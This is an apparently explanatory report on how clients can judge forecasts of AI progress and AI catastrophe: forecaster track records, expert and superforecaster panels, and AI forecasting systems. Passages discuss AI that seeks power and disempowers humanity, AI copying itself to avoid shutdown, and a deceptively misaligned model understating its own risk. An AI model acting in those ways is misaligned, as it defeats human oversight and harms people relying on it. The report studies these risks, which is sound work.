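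The new dates could be wrong too. But a group that grows more confident in its estimate in August and abandons it in November was probably too confident in August. A client who had bought the August forecast for a two-year plan would have needed to know about the change quickly.

### Where forecasters expected too much

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario's numerical predictions, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a change that the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16 months. Some other forecasters who expected fast progress did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* records one who gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, but none of the models did.

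Forecasters have also overestimated some of AI's effects on society. The AI Digest group expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure was about 0.6%. According to Todd, most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

The record on biological misuse is mixed, so a client can't assume that forecasters' errors will all run in one direction. FRI's chief executive mentions studies of "uplift", which measure how much AI helps people such as novices do a task, as an exception to forecasters' usual tendency to underestimate AI. But Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. The AI Digest forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from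 medium to high in 2025, which it did.

Benchmark scores may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Naam found that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Forecasters who underestimate a benchmark score can therefore still overestimate its practical consequences.

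### One large miss or a faulty method

An Astral Codex Ten post, written after conversations with researchers at FRI, describes two ways to interpret forecasters' errors on AI capabilities. The first is that these capabilities tend to improve together, so the errors from 2022 to 2026 might count as one wrong forecast. On this view, good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and their results on AI should improve once the unusual run ends. The second is that their usual method doesn't suit AI. Superforecasters tend to start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly if the pace of change keeps rising.

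Correlation explains why the XPT's superforecasters missed four AI results at once. It explains less well why similar errors continued for years, because each new set of forecasters could start from the latest scores. Some XPT participants cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating AI. LEAP's panelists had three more years of evidence and still set their FrontierMath forecasts too low.

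The fault may lie in the choice of trend rather than in the use of base rates. Todd describes two mistakes that a better choice of trend would have avoided. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%. When the score is 10%, a forecaster who expects another two-point gain will predict 12%, while one who expects another doubling will predict 20%.

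Forecasters could have used a better reference class for MATH too. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how quickly scores rise after researchers introduce a benchmark. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Anyone who had looked at several such cases would have taken the possibility of a jump in MATH scores more seriously.

Extending simple trends has sometimes worked well. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used a straight-line trend to project that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026, which is roughly what happened.

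Even a well-chosen trend will underestimate progress if AI speeds up its own development. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters gave median probabilities of only 20.5% and 18% to a threefold acceleration in AI progress, even if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. In November 2026, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This makes the older base rates less trustworthy, but it doesn't settle the earlier forecast, because the estimated speedup is less than threefold and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

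Forecasts of capabilities have been wrong repeatedly, so a faulty method is the more convincing explanation. But there have been only a handful of separate forecasting rounds, and the AI Digest survey did well on several benchmarks, so there isn't enough evidence to calculate a standard correction for every AI forecast.

### Adjusting a forecast before using it

A buyer should ask for the group's record on AI questions separately and check the direction of its errors, which a Brier score doesn't show. If the group is unbiased, results should fall above its median forecasts about half the time, and the chance that eight independent results would all fall above them is 1 in 256. Eight benchmark scores that rose because of the same new model would be much weaker evidence of bias, because they aren't independent.

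For each capability question, the group should also provide two simple projections, one assuming the score rises by as many points each year as it did in the latest year, and one assuming it rises by the same percentage. The percentage growth can't continue for long as a score nears 100%, but a panel that forecasts a lower score than both projections should explain what it expects to slow progress.

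The buyer can then test whether faster AI progress than forecast would change the decision. Suppose a group gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by the end of 2027, and a 45% chance by the end of 2028. It also gives a 10% chance that this ability would lead to a very large loss. The chance of a loss by this route is therefore 2% by the end of 2027. If AI develops a year faster than the group expects, the 45% applies to 2027 and the chance of a loss rises to 4.5%. A developer whose safeguard breaks even at a 4% chance of a loss would buy it at 4.5% but not at 2%.

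One year is a reasonable shift for such a test, since some LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 came true at least a year early. The shifted date tests the decision and shouldn't replace the group's estimate. The 10% stays the same, because evidence that forecasters underestimate capabilities doesn't show that they underestimate the resulting harm. If a group expects very fast progress, the buyer should also try a later date, because *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

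## Choosing between generalist forecasters and subject experts

A client who wants the probability of an AI catastrophe can ask generalists with good forecasting scores, people who study AI, or both. In the XPT, FRI put the same long-range questions to both groups. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The table gives the medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

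| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

If a measure against catastrophe breaks even at a 5% risk, it would be worth buying on the experts' estimate for 2100 but not on the superforecasters', so the client's choice of panel would determine the decision.

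Part of the gap between experts and superforecasters has little to do with AI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but the experts' median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 20%, compared with 9% for the superforecasters.

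Some decisions don't depend on the choice of panel. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both the generalist forecasters and the subject experts gave AI the largest share, so a funder that only needed to rank risks could have asked either group.

### Differences of wording and differences of people

The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, 2.13%, is close to the experts' figure for extinction, 3%. A client who saw only these two numbers might think the groups agreed.

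The XPT is useful here because both groups answered both questions. Their estimates for 2100 depended about as much on how the question was worded as on who answered it. The lowest estimate (superforecasters on extinction) and the highest (experts on catastrophe) differ by a factor of about 32. Changing the event from extinction to catastrophe multiplies the superforecasters' estimate by 5.6, and switching from superforecasters to experts multiplies it by 5.6 again. If the group is changed first, that change accounts for a factor of 8 and the change of event for a factor of 4.

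The effect of the question is harder to separate from the effect of the forecasters when comparing different studies. Samotsvety published its estimates in September 2022, while the XPT was still running. Its 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 is about 66 times the XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction, but most people could survive a takeover. Samotsvety's estimate also assumes that no other catastrophe comes first, which explains little of the gap. If the chance of an earlier catastrophe is 9%, ruling it out raises an estimate by at most a tenth. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between takeover and extinction and from differences between the forecasters. How much each contributes is unknown because nobody asked both groups the same question.

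The same eleven Samotsvety forecasters gave a higher figure, 38%, for the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI if someone builds AGI by 2070. Their individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%, even though they are all generalists with strong records and a few are superforecasters. Deciding to ask generalists therefore does not narrow the answer much.

The answer format can matter even more than the event being forecast. FRI also surveyed the public about extinction, and estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The two versions gave different example probabilities, which may have caused some of the drop. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. That is plausible, but a small fraction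 of a millionfold effect would still be much larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters. The background material for the XPT's AI questions also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and some participants may have stayed near that number.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report and estimate the same probabilities. The table shows Carlsmith's original figures and the superforecasters' combined figures from May 2023.

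| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
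| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous AI was more likely to appear than Carlsmith did, but far less likely to cause a catastrophe if it did. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%, and those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. This breakdown is much more useful to a client than the overall estimates of 1% from the superforecasters and 5% from Carlsmith. The client could, for instance, ask people who run power grids or plan for military emergencies about the fourth and fifth premises, on which an AI researcher has no special authority.

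The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, but their estimate for the whole argument was 1%. This can happen when an organizer combines the answers to each question separately, because the typical answers to the six questions may come from different people. A client who asks for estimates of each step should also ask each person for an estimate of the whole argument.

The same superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Assuming it arrived by then, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by that route. One panel's forecasts therefore yield 1%, 2.4% and 6%, and someone quoting them carelessly could pick whichever suited their argument.

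Carlsmith moved his own view only somewhat towards the superforecasters', and he gave three reasons for not moving further. The arguments in their reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He didn't know how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven, unless he also found their arguments persuasive. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

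The second reason is the best of the three. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found no link in the XPT between short-run accuracy and long-run views on risk. The third reason is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it because he didn't say what his estimate would have been without that allowance. A client should give the first less weight, because an expert could use it to dismiss almost any panel, and the person who built an argument is badly placed to judge whether objections to it succeed.

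### Eight weeks of argument

If the two sides disagree only because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, a client could resolve the disagreement by having them discuss it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in what it called an adversarial collaboration, with 22 people who already disagreed strongly. The 11 "concerned" participants were subject experts, referred by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

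FRI asked participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defining such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussions. FRI had picked these people because they disagreed, so the final gap doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters usually differ.

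Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and some of them expected AI to need physical as well as intellectual abilities. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics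 wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The XPT's estimates for catastrophe were also closer together for later deadlines. Many sceptics therefore weren't dismissing the danger, and some thought their own estimates for this century were worryingly high. But a government planning for the next 20 years still has to choose between the two groups, because it needs to know whether the harm will come soon.

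FRI also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, FRI expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 percentage points, so a client who waits for it can expect about 95% of the disagreement to remain. The groups also tended to look for different evidence. The concerned group's top questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI caught seeking power. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that people were partly following their peers.

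One reader of FRI's summary argued that if an argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good predictive records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. Another replied, in effect, that anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory, whereas a sceptic can just point to the past. The first reader's point would be decisive if the sceptics had equally good records on AI. But Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have, so their scepticism is weaker evidence against an argument about AI than against one about elections.

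### Who agrees to take part

The people described as "AI experts" can differ greatly depending on how the organizer finds them. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, against 19% of the superforecasters), even though the tournament offered money for good performance and for staying to the end. One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which could make them more willing to accept arguments about extinction.

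Differences in experts' willingness to join a panel can change its median estimate. Suppose a field has 100 experts, of whom 20 put the risk at 10% and 80 put it at 1%, so the median is 1%. If half of the worried experts accept an invitation but only a tenth of the others do, the panel will have ten worried members and eight others, and its median will be 10%.

Samotsvety disclosed a similar skew. It had added some strong forecasters through social connections, which tied the group more closely to effective altruism. The five members who joined without close ties to the movement gave the lower figure for a takeover, 14%, which is still high compared with the XPT's forecasts. They weren't simply more doubtful about AI, since they were slightly more confident than the whole group that it would transform the economy by 2100 (86% against 81%). But most of the group had read or skimmed Carlsmith's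 report, and the group discussed it over several weekly meetings, so these five aren't an independent check on their colleagues.

A client shouldn't exclude everyone with such ties. Some people study AI, conclude that it is dangerous, and then go to meetings with others who agree, so excluding them would penalize them for their conclusion. Superforecasters are also a selected group, because they earned their status on questions about the next few months, when the status quo often holds.

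Comparing the XPT with LEAP gives a rough idea of how much recruitment matters. LEAP's experts, who were recruited from a wider range of fields, gave a median of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The XPT's AI experts had given 12% in 2022 for a catastrophe defined in much the same way, before nearly four years of faster progress than most people expected. Some experts may have become less worried, but the simplest explanation for the lower figure is that FRI asked different experts. By contrast, in a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, the median for extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100 was 25%.

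### LEAP's ninth wave

FRI collected those LEAP forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the panel's ninth wave of questions. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers a much smaller kind of disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

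On this question, the superforecasters were the more worried group. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying these by each group's probability that the event ever happens gives roughly 16% to 18% by 2031 and 31% to 35% by 2035. The groups most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Both also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. For questions like these, a client has little to gain from deliberating at length over which group to choose.

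FRI asked about catastrophe under slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. The middle column gives the experts' medians when FRI specified no scenario.

| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Slow progress | No scenario given | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
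| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about 12 for 2030. These increases are comparable to the gap between the XPT's two groups. Two panels could therefore seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is when they disagree about how fast it will improve. The client should also ask for the probability of each scenario. Experts expected smaller effects on crime. They forecast that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $46 billion by 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

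All of those scenario figures come from experts. FRI's published summary of the wave doesn't include superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, which a client would most want to compare with the XPT's 2.13%. Their 70% for the smaller event can't substitute for those medians. Carlsmith's reviewers were more pessimistic than he was about the early stages of a disaster and much more optimistic about the late ones, and LEAP's superforecasters may well think the same way.

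### The MIT panel

A second large panel gave much more alarming estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted for MIT in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and revised their answers. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*.

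LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance, about 70 times lower than the MIT panel's top figure. Most of that gap comes from how the two groups defined catastrophe. LEAP defined it as an event that kills more than 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, discussing the same threshold in the XPT, doubted whether any event in recorded history had clearly met it. The MIT experts counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilization-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy.

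LEAP's smaller event is a fairer comparison because it has the same $100 billion threshold as the MIT panel's. LEAP's experts gave it about a 16% chance by 2031. The MIT panel gave a single risk a higher probability than that, even with a higher threshold for deaths and an earlier deadline. Some of the remaining difference may come from the MIT panel counting damage to democracy and assuming that nobody does anything new about the risks.

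The answer format may also have raised the estimates. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reports that the experts spread their probabilities over a severity scale from one (negligible) to five (catastrophic). Someone with no idea might put 20% on each level, and the panel's highest figures for catastrophe were very near 20%. This doesn't prove that the scale inflated the results, but such inflation would help explain why all 24 risks, from discrimination to bioweapons, stayed above 5% even when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions.

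Adding the 24 figures together would be a mistake because the risks overlap heavily. A cyberattack, for example, could count under both of the top two headings. If just the 18 larger risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%.

The study is better suited to comparing risks than to checking whether a risk's probability exceeds a break-even level. Saeri and colleagues set out to establish priorities, and didn't select their experts for forecasting accuracy. Even on priorities, the experts agreed only weakly, as only about 27% of them put the most commonly named concern, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three.

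### Putting together a mixed panel

For questions about AI capabilities, a client should give AI experts at least half the seats, because generalists have done badly on them. For questions about harm within a few years, the client needs people who know the likely targets. To estimate losses from cyberattacks, for example, it needs insurers and network defenders as well as AI researchers. For questions about catastrophe over decades, neither group has shown that it should be relied on alone, so equal numbers of each are the most defensible choice.

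The client should set those numbers before it learns what anyone thinks. It should also avoid finding experts mainly by asking other experts, since people tend to recommend those they agree with. Drawing names at random from the authors at large AI conferences takes more work but gives a fairer cross-section. The client should ask everyone it invites, including those who decline, one short question about the risk. If the people who decline give 1% and those who accept give 10%, the client will know that its panel is not typical of the people it invited. The final report should state how many people the client invited, how many accepted, how many dropped out, how the client found each person, and any ties they have to AI companies or to movements with a position on AI risk.

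A few seats should go to people with both forecasting and subject expertise, such as AI researchers whose past forecasts have been scored for accuracy. They are scarce, but they can tell the generalists when a technical claim is wrong and the specialists when a forecast ignores the base rate.

Every panelist should answer the same questions, including at least two levels of harm and the main steps in between. Discussion should be short and aimed at finding the step where panelists begin to disagree. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, thought the debate had mostly run out of new arguments after a couple of weeks, and that participants had spread their effort too thinly over 59 questions. Others complained that replies took a week or more and that they knew their teammates only by anonymous usernames. A few video calls among five people about one disputed premise would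 probably achieve more, though the experience of FRI's eight-week project suggests that commissioners should not expect the panelists to agree by the end.

### When to report two answers

When a panel is divided, its median can depend on a single member. Suppose every generalist says 0.4% and every expert says 3%. The median is 0.4% with eleven generalists and ten experts, but 3% with ten generalists and eleven experts. Averaging is no better when the groups are very far apart, because the result doesn't represent what either group believes. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration had medians of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average of those medians is about 10%, and their geometric mean is about 1.5%.

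The client should therefore compare the two medians with its break-even probability. If both fall on the same side of it, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision, and the summary can give one combined figure as long as the separate medians appear later in the report. If they fall on opposite sides, the summary should give both medians and the spread within each group. That spread can be wider than the gap between the groups. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of XPT participants put the chance of extinction from AI at between about one in a million and 37%.

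Karger defended this way of presenting results to Rodriguez and Harris. He said both groups might be wrong, but once their figures are available, people in a policy debate can explain where they stand and why. A minister reading such a summary might learn that AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 12% and generalists at 2%, that both expect very capable AI, and that they disagree about whether people could contain it. Either estimate would justify a measure that breaks even at a 1% risk, but the case for one that breaks even at 5% depends on which group the minister believes.

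## Deciding whether to use AI systems as forecasters

A client putting together a panel can also buy forecasts from AI systems, which answer in minutes for a few dollars. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence about their accuracy on the conditional, long-range and very unlikely events that matter in AI risk. Most of the systems also run on models made by companies whose products the client may want to assess.

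### How the systems work

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, controlled by a program that takes it through a research process. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the investment firm Bridgewater. The program gives the question to several copies of the model, which work independently. Each copy searches for news, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and then gives a probability with its reasons. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements in their reasoning. It runs its own searches to settle them, often by looking up a base rate or checking a disputed fact, and then gives a single probability.

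The system needs several attempts because any one can miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of the attempts was hard to beat. When they asked a model to read the forecasts and choose a final one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. Having the model research the disagreements between forecasts worked better.

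Language models tend to hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event that deserves 85%, so the last step is a statistical correction that moves each forecast away from 50%. One way is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1), and a forecast of 2% (1 to 49) becomes 0.29% (1 to 343). If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk is above 0.4%, a developer would buy it at 2% but not at 0.29%, so a correction fitted to ordinary questions could reverse the decision. The client should ask for the forecast before and after the correction, and for evidence that the correction works on events with probabilities below 5%.

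Some systems also limit how extreme a forecast can be. According to Metaculus's review *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), 38% of the prize winners in one tournament did this. A limit reduces the damage when a model misreads an article and makes a near-certain forecast that is wrong. But a system with a floor of 1% can't report a risk of 0.1%, and a client who doesn't know about the floor might mistake the 1% for the system's actual estimate.

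### What the 2026 tests found

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events, so models can't have learned the answers in training. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system by 0.017 Brier points, roughly a year of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

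By July, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions. FRI said the results fitted parity better than AI superiority because the margins of error overlapped so much.

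The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The latest models answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating account for much of their accuracy. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

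The market questions also came with the market's own price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed signs of improving on it, and that evidence disappears after correcting for the number of entries tested. ForecastBench's simple models scored 68 out of 100 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, while answering 50% to every question scores 50. Those models couldn't search the news, so a full forecasting system should score higher than 51.5 without a price. But most AI catastrophes have no actively traded market, so a client should ask how a system has done on questions that had no market price.

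AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a live contest of about fifty questions that ended on 5 September. In the spring, humans had taken the top two places. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

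The cup doesn't show that AI beats the best people, since anyone can enter and many top forecasters may not have. Luck also matters a lot over fifty questions. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest, which favours software that can check the news at all hours.

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison between its Pro Forecasters and the best AI systems, or bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten Pros and ten bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on other questions, then combined each team's forecasts. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The last column of the table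 converts the average score back into that ratio. The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
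| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Together with the cup results, this is good evidence that the best AI systems and the best people forecast about equally well on questions lasting up to four months.

### What a client gains

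Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch's AI system, which cited 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

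Cheap forecasts also make longer track records possible. Telling correct forecasts of 1% from mistaken forecasts of 0.1% takes about 2,000 questions, which a system could answer for $16,000 at $8 each. Finding that many suitable questions would be the hard part. The client would also need to know which version of the system produced the record, because sellers replace the underlying model whenever a better one comes out.

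A seller can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and run it again. Human forecasters can't repeat a test this way because they can't forget the outcome. But the outcome can leak into the system's test if the model learned it in training or if a search returns an article that someone updated later. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't fix this. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know.

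Even a small leak of answers can make a system look more accurate than it is. In a test on past questions, Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111, where lower is better. If the system were no better than the superforecasters but knew the answers to 3% of the questions, its score would fall from 0.111 to about 0.108. Alur and colleagues built software to detect leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate. A client should use results on past events to improve a system, but judge its accuracy on live questions.

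An AI system can also read confidential documents that a developer wouldn't show to an outside panel, such as internal safety tests. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026) advertises a small forecasting model that can run privately in a client's own cloud. Such a model may be less accurate, since the small specialized models in Metaculus's review hadn't matched the best general ones. If the system runs on another company's servers, a developer could send its secrets to a rival, and even the system's web searches could reveal what the developer is working on.

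Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times, and one of Mantic's directors told CNA that some companies and government agencies had built its AI into their work. The company wouldn't name its customers, so outsiders can't check what it forecast for them or how well it did.

### Conditional and long-range questions

A developer choosing a safeguard needs conditional forecasts of the chance of a loss with and without it. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them around November 2025. FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test. They are also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study cause and effect, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see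 what happens.

A client can look for some errors before outcomes are known by checking whether a system's answers are consistent. For example, a system might give a 30% chance that AI will be able to carry out a certain attack, a 10% chance of a large loss if it can, and a 1% chance if it can't. The overall chance of a large loss should then be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%. If the system gives 6% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong.

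*Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this kind of check to seven leading models and found that two were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. That would be fine for an election forecast, but it is five times the 0.4% at which the $200 million safeguard breaks even. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against models' forecasts of share returns. The models were more inconsistent when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could increase the inconsistency tenfold. A client should therefore put the same question in several wordings and see how much the answer changes.

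AI forecasting systems have no long-range track record because good ones haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better on questions that run for years, but he has no rigorous test to support that. Researchers would like to train a model with no knowledge of recent decades and have it forecast them. This would test long-range forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes, provided the researchers could keep all later information out.

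Like human forecasters, AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI progress. One possible cause is the instructions they receive. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Asking the model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't solve the problem. According to the FRI researchers, the model then just raises every AI-related estimate without working out what rapid progress would imply.

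### When a developer's model assesses that developer

FutureSearch has published a forecast giving a 78% chance that, by 21 May 2027, Anthropic will either announce that a model has crossed one of the company's next safety thresholds or activate the equivalent safeguards. The reasoning relies heavily on Anthropic's own safety framework, roadmap and model reports, and on a November stock-market filing. A developer could therefore lower such a forecast just by wording its documents more cautiously.

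The conflict is worse if the forecasting system also runs on the developer's model. The developer decides how to train that model, including how it answers questions about the company, and could unintentionally make its answers too reassuring. If the question is whether the model itself is secretly misaligned, its answer is almost worthless, because a misaligned model capable of deception could give the same low probability as a safe one.

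Clients can test whether AI models favour their own developers by having each model assess its developer's products and a rival's. For example, if developers A and B each had a model, both models would assess both developers' products.

| Forecasting model | Risk from A's products | Risk from B's products |
|---|---|---|
| Made by A | 4% | 7% |
| Made by B | 6% | 5% |

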